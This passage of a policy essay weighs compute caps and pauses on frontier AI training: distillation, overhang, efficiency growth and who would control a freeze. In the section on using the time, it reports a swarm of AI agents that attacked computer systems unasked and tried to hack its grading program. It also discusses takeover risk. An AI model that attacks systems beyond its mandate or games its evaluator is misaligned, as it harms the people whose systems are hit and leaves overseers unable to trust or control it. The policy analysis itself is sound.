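The other reply is that followers learn from leaders. Through distillation, a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. If the leaders stopped, there would be no stronger models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. The AI Futures Project uses this to argue that an American slowdown would slow China too. The efficiency estimates reflect conditions in which the leaders kept advancing, so they probably overstate how fast anyone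 would catch up during a pause.

Limits on the largest training runs suit the risk of losing control of AI better than the risk of misuse. Loss of control is more likely to come first from the most capable systems, which will keep needing the most compute. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, any developer who reaches the same capability is a problem, even years later.

### What governments can limit

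Governments could see and limit large training runs by companies that operate openly, most of which are American. Finding a hidden cluster is harder, as the work on treaty verification shows, and training methods that need little communication between sites would make it even harder.

A further gap matters for existential risk: a cap on training runs would not limit the work AI does to help build its successors. Amodei says this work is why AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026. When thousands of AI agents write code and run experiments for a developer, most of the computing they use is inference, which a meter on the chip can't distinguish from the inference used to answer customers. That is one reason to put auditors inside companies, where they can find out what the agents are doing.

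### How much time a limit would buy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, developers get the equivalent of 15 times as much compute each year and reach a hundredfold gain in 1.7 years. If governments froze the size of training runs, efficiency alone would take 4.2 years to give the same gain, a delay of two and a half years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the freeze would delay the hundredfold gain by only about ten months, from 1.2 years to 2.

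The freeze would do better than this if many efficiency gains appear only in larger runs, because stopping the growth would slow those gains too. It would do worse if AI systems speed up the research.

Tadepalli studies the second possibility with a model of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI research keeps accelerating without additional chips or researchers. In the model, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the research that a given number of chips can do has to grow faster than the research effort behind it. On a logarithmic scale, that efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, which is barely above the 1 that the model requires. The comparable ratio for taking over tasks is 3.45.

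Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure reflects how much the published estimates differ and is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency matters more than everything else in the model combined.

An explosion of this kind would happen with a fixed number of chips, so a cap on chips or on the size of training runs would not prevent it. Tadepalli suggests that regulators slow efficiency gains instead, and calculates that cutting the efficiency ratio by about 6% would be enough at the central estimate. But it is unclear how anyone would enforce that, since an efficiency gain may be an idea in one engineer's head, and the US government has already failed to restrict one algorithm, RSA.

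The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Ho thinks this compute is probably a strong bottleneck, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. If he is right, limiting the compute available for research would slow AI progress considerably, even if AI systems did all the thinking.

### When the limit ends

Critics of pauses worry about compute overhang, the unused capacity that builds up while a limit is in force. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year and efficiency improves threefold, the first training run after a one-year freeze could have 7.5 times the effective compute of the last one before it. If efficiency improves tenfold, it could have 25 times as much. Developers might have reached the same point without the freeze, but they would have built several models on the way, and researchers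 could have learned from the failures of each.

The AI Futures Project adds that companies could use a pause to prepare, for instance by generating training data in advance, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

A regulator could lift the limit in steps. A 7.5-fold jump is about three doublings, so the regulator could double the limit three times, with a round of safety tests after each increase. This fails if the agreement collapses before the last increase and everyone starts training at once. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also cap chip production, which would keep the unused stock small but make compute scarcer for everyone.

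The AI Futures Project points out that restricting companies to a constant share of compute gains most of its extra time early, while the models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models could help with safety research. A rule that blocked work only when the risk was high could provide this later time, but only if someone judged the risk correctly.

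### Using the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently enough to show the problems researchers wanted to study. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that this has changed. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. An extra year or two to study such behaviour, he writes, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

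Anthropic has tried a small version, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moving staff to safety and security. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This shows that a company can do useful work in six weeks. But fixing security holes is a well-understood job, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to make a highly capable system reliably do what people want. Anthropic waits only 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The AI Futures Project would make companies wait about nine months.

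Mowshowitz doubts that careful work over a modest period will be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he criticizes Amodei for asserting, without giving reasons, that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't be. The MIRI treaty avoids the question of how long safety takes by halting dangerous development until it can proceed without the risk. But such a halt could last for decades, and because the compute requirement is falling, a long halt is much harder to maintain than a short one.

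Nobody has measured how much risk a slowdown would remove. To illustrate how strict risk limits would work, the AI Futures Project supposes that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI taking over irreversibly and that the limits reduce it to about 40%. These limits are part of the group's scheme for judging risk directly, which it expects to work better than compute shares if governments run it well.

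### Models that already exist

A limit on new training runs does nothing about existing models, which become more dangerous as they become cheaper to run. If the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a cyberattack that needs $1 million of computing today would cost $10,000 to $40,000 in two years. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaves as badly as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.

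Defenders of compute limits can reply that they want to stop the next, more dangerous model, and that the models it would replace are a smaller threat. This is true, but if today's models turn out to be dangerous enough, governments will also need defences against their use. A pause on training would at least give them longer to prepare.

### Who would hold the controls

Any authority that could stop the world's largest AI projects would have enormous power, and some people already object to who is making the current proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A freeze tends to preserve the leading companies' advantage.

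Governments could abuse these powers too. The AI Futures Project considers compute shares less open to abuse than risk assessments, because the same percentage applies to every frontier company, so an official can't use it to punish one that the government dislikes. A flat rule does have that advantage, but chip licences don't, because a regulator could refuse them to a single owner.

Leaving AI unregulated wouldn't keep power dispersed either. O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI could concentrate power, for instance by helping autocratic governments watch their citizens or by making people dependent on a few corporations. A company with a system far ahead of everyone else's might be harder to restrain than a regulator that answers to courts and voters. The best protection is probably to divide the authority, so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can stop a data centre,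 and to give the limits an expiry date. An international body with enough power to enforce a long global pause would be much harder to keep accountable.

### Controls in the middle of a race

Many supporters of American chip controls want them to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, rather than to lower existential risk. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents limits on China's access to chips as essential if the United States and its allies are to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Amodei's September essay combined both aims. He wanted to coordinate with China on slowing down while restricting the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment it could buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

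The commentator Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. He adds that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Amodei's side reasonably answers that a country with a large lead can slow down without losing it, while one that is only just ahead will be afraid to slow down. Chip controls could provide that lead. But a lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to be careful, and the president who would have to make that choice has said he doesn't want to. The controls may also lead China to race harder and to build its own chips, which would be beyond the reach of any American mechanism.

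O'Gara and colleagues describe how checks could instead remove one reason to hurry. Each competitor speeds up partly because it suspects the others of breaking the rules, and reliable evidence that they aren't would ease that suspicion. Each side would need evidence about the other, though. Location checks run for the Commerce Department would give American officials information about chips in other countries, but would give Chinese officials none about American training runs.
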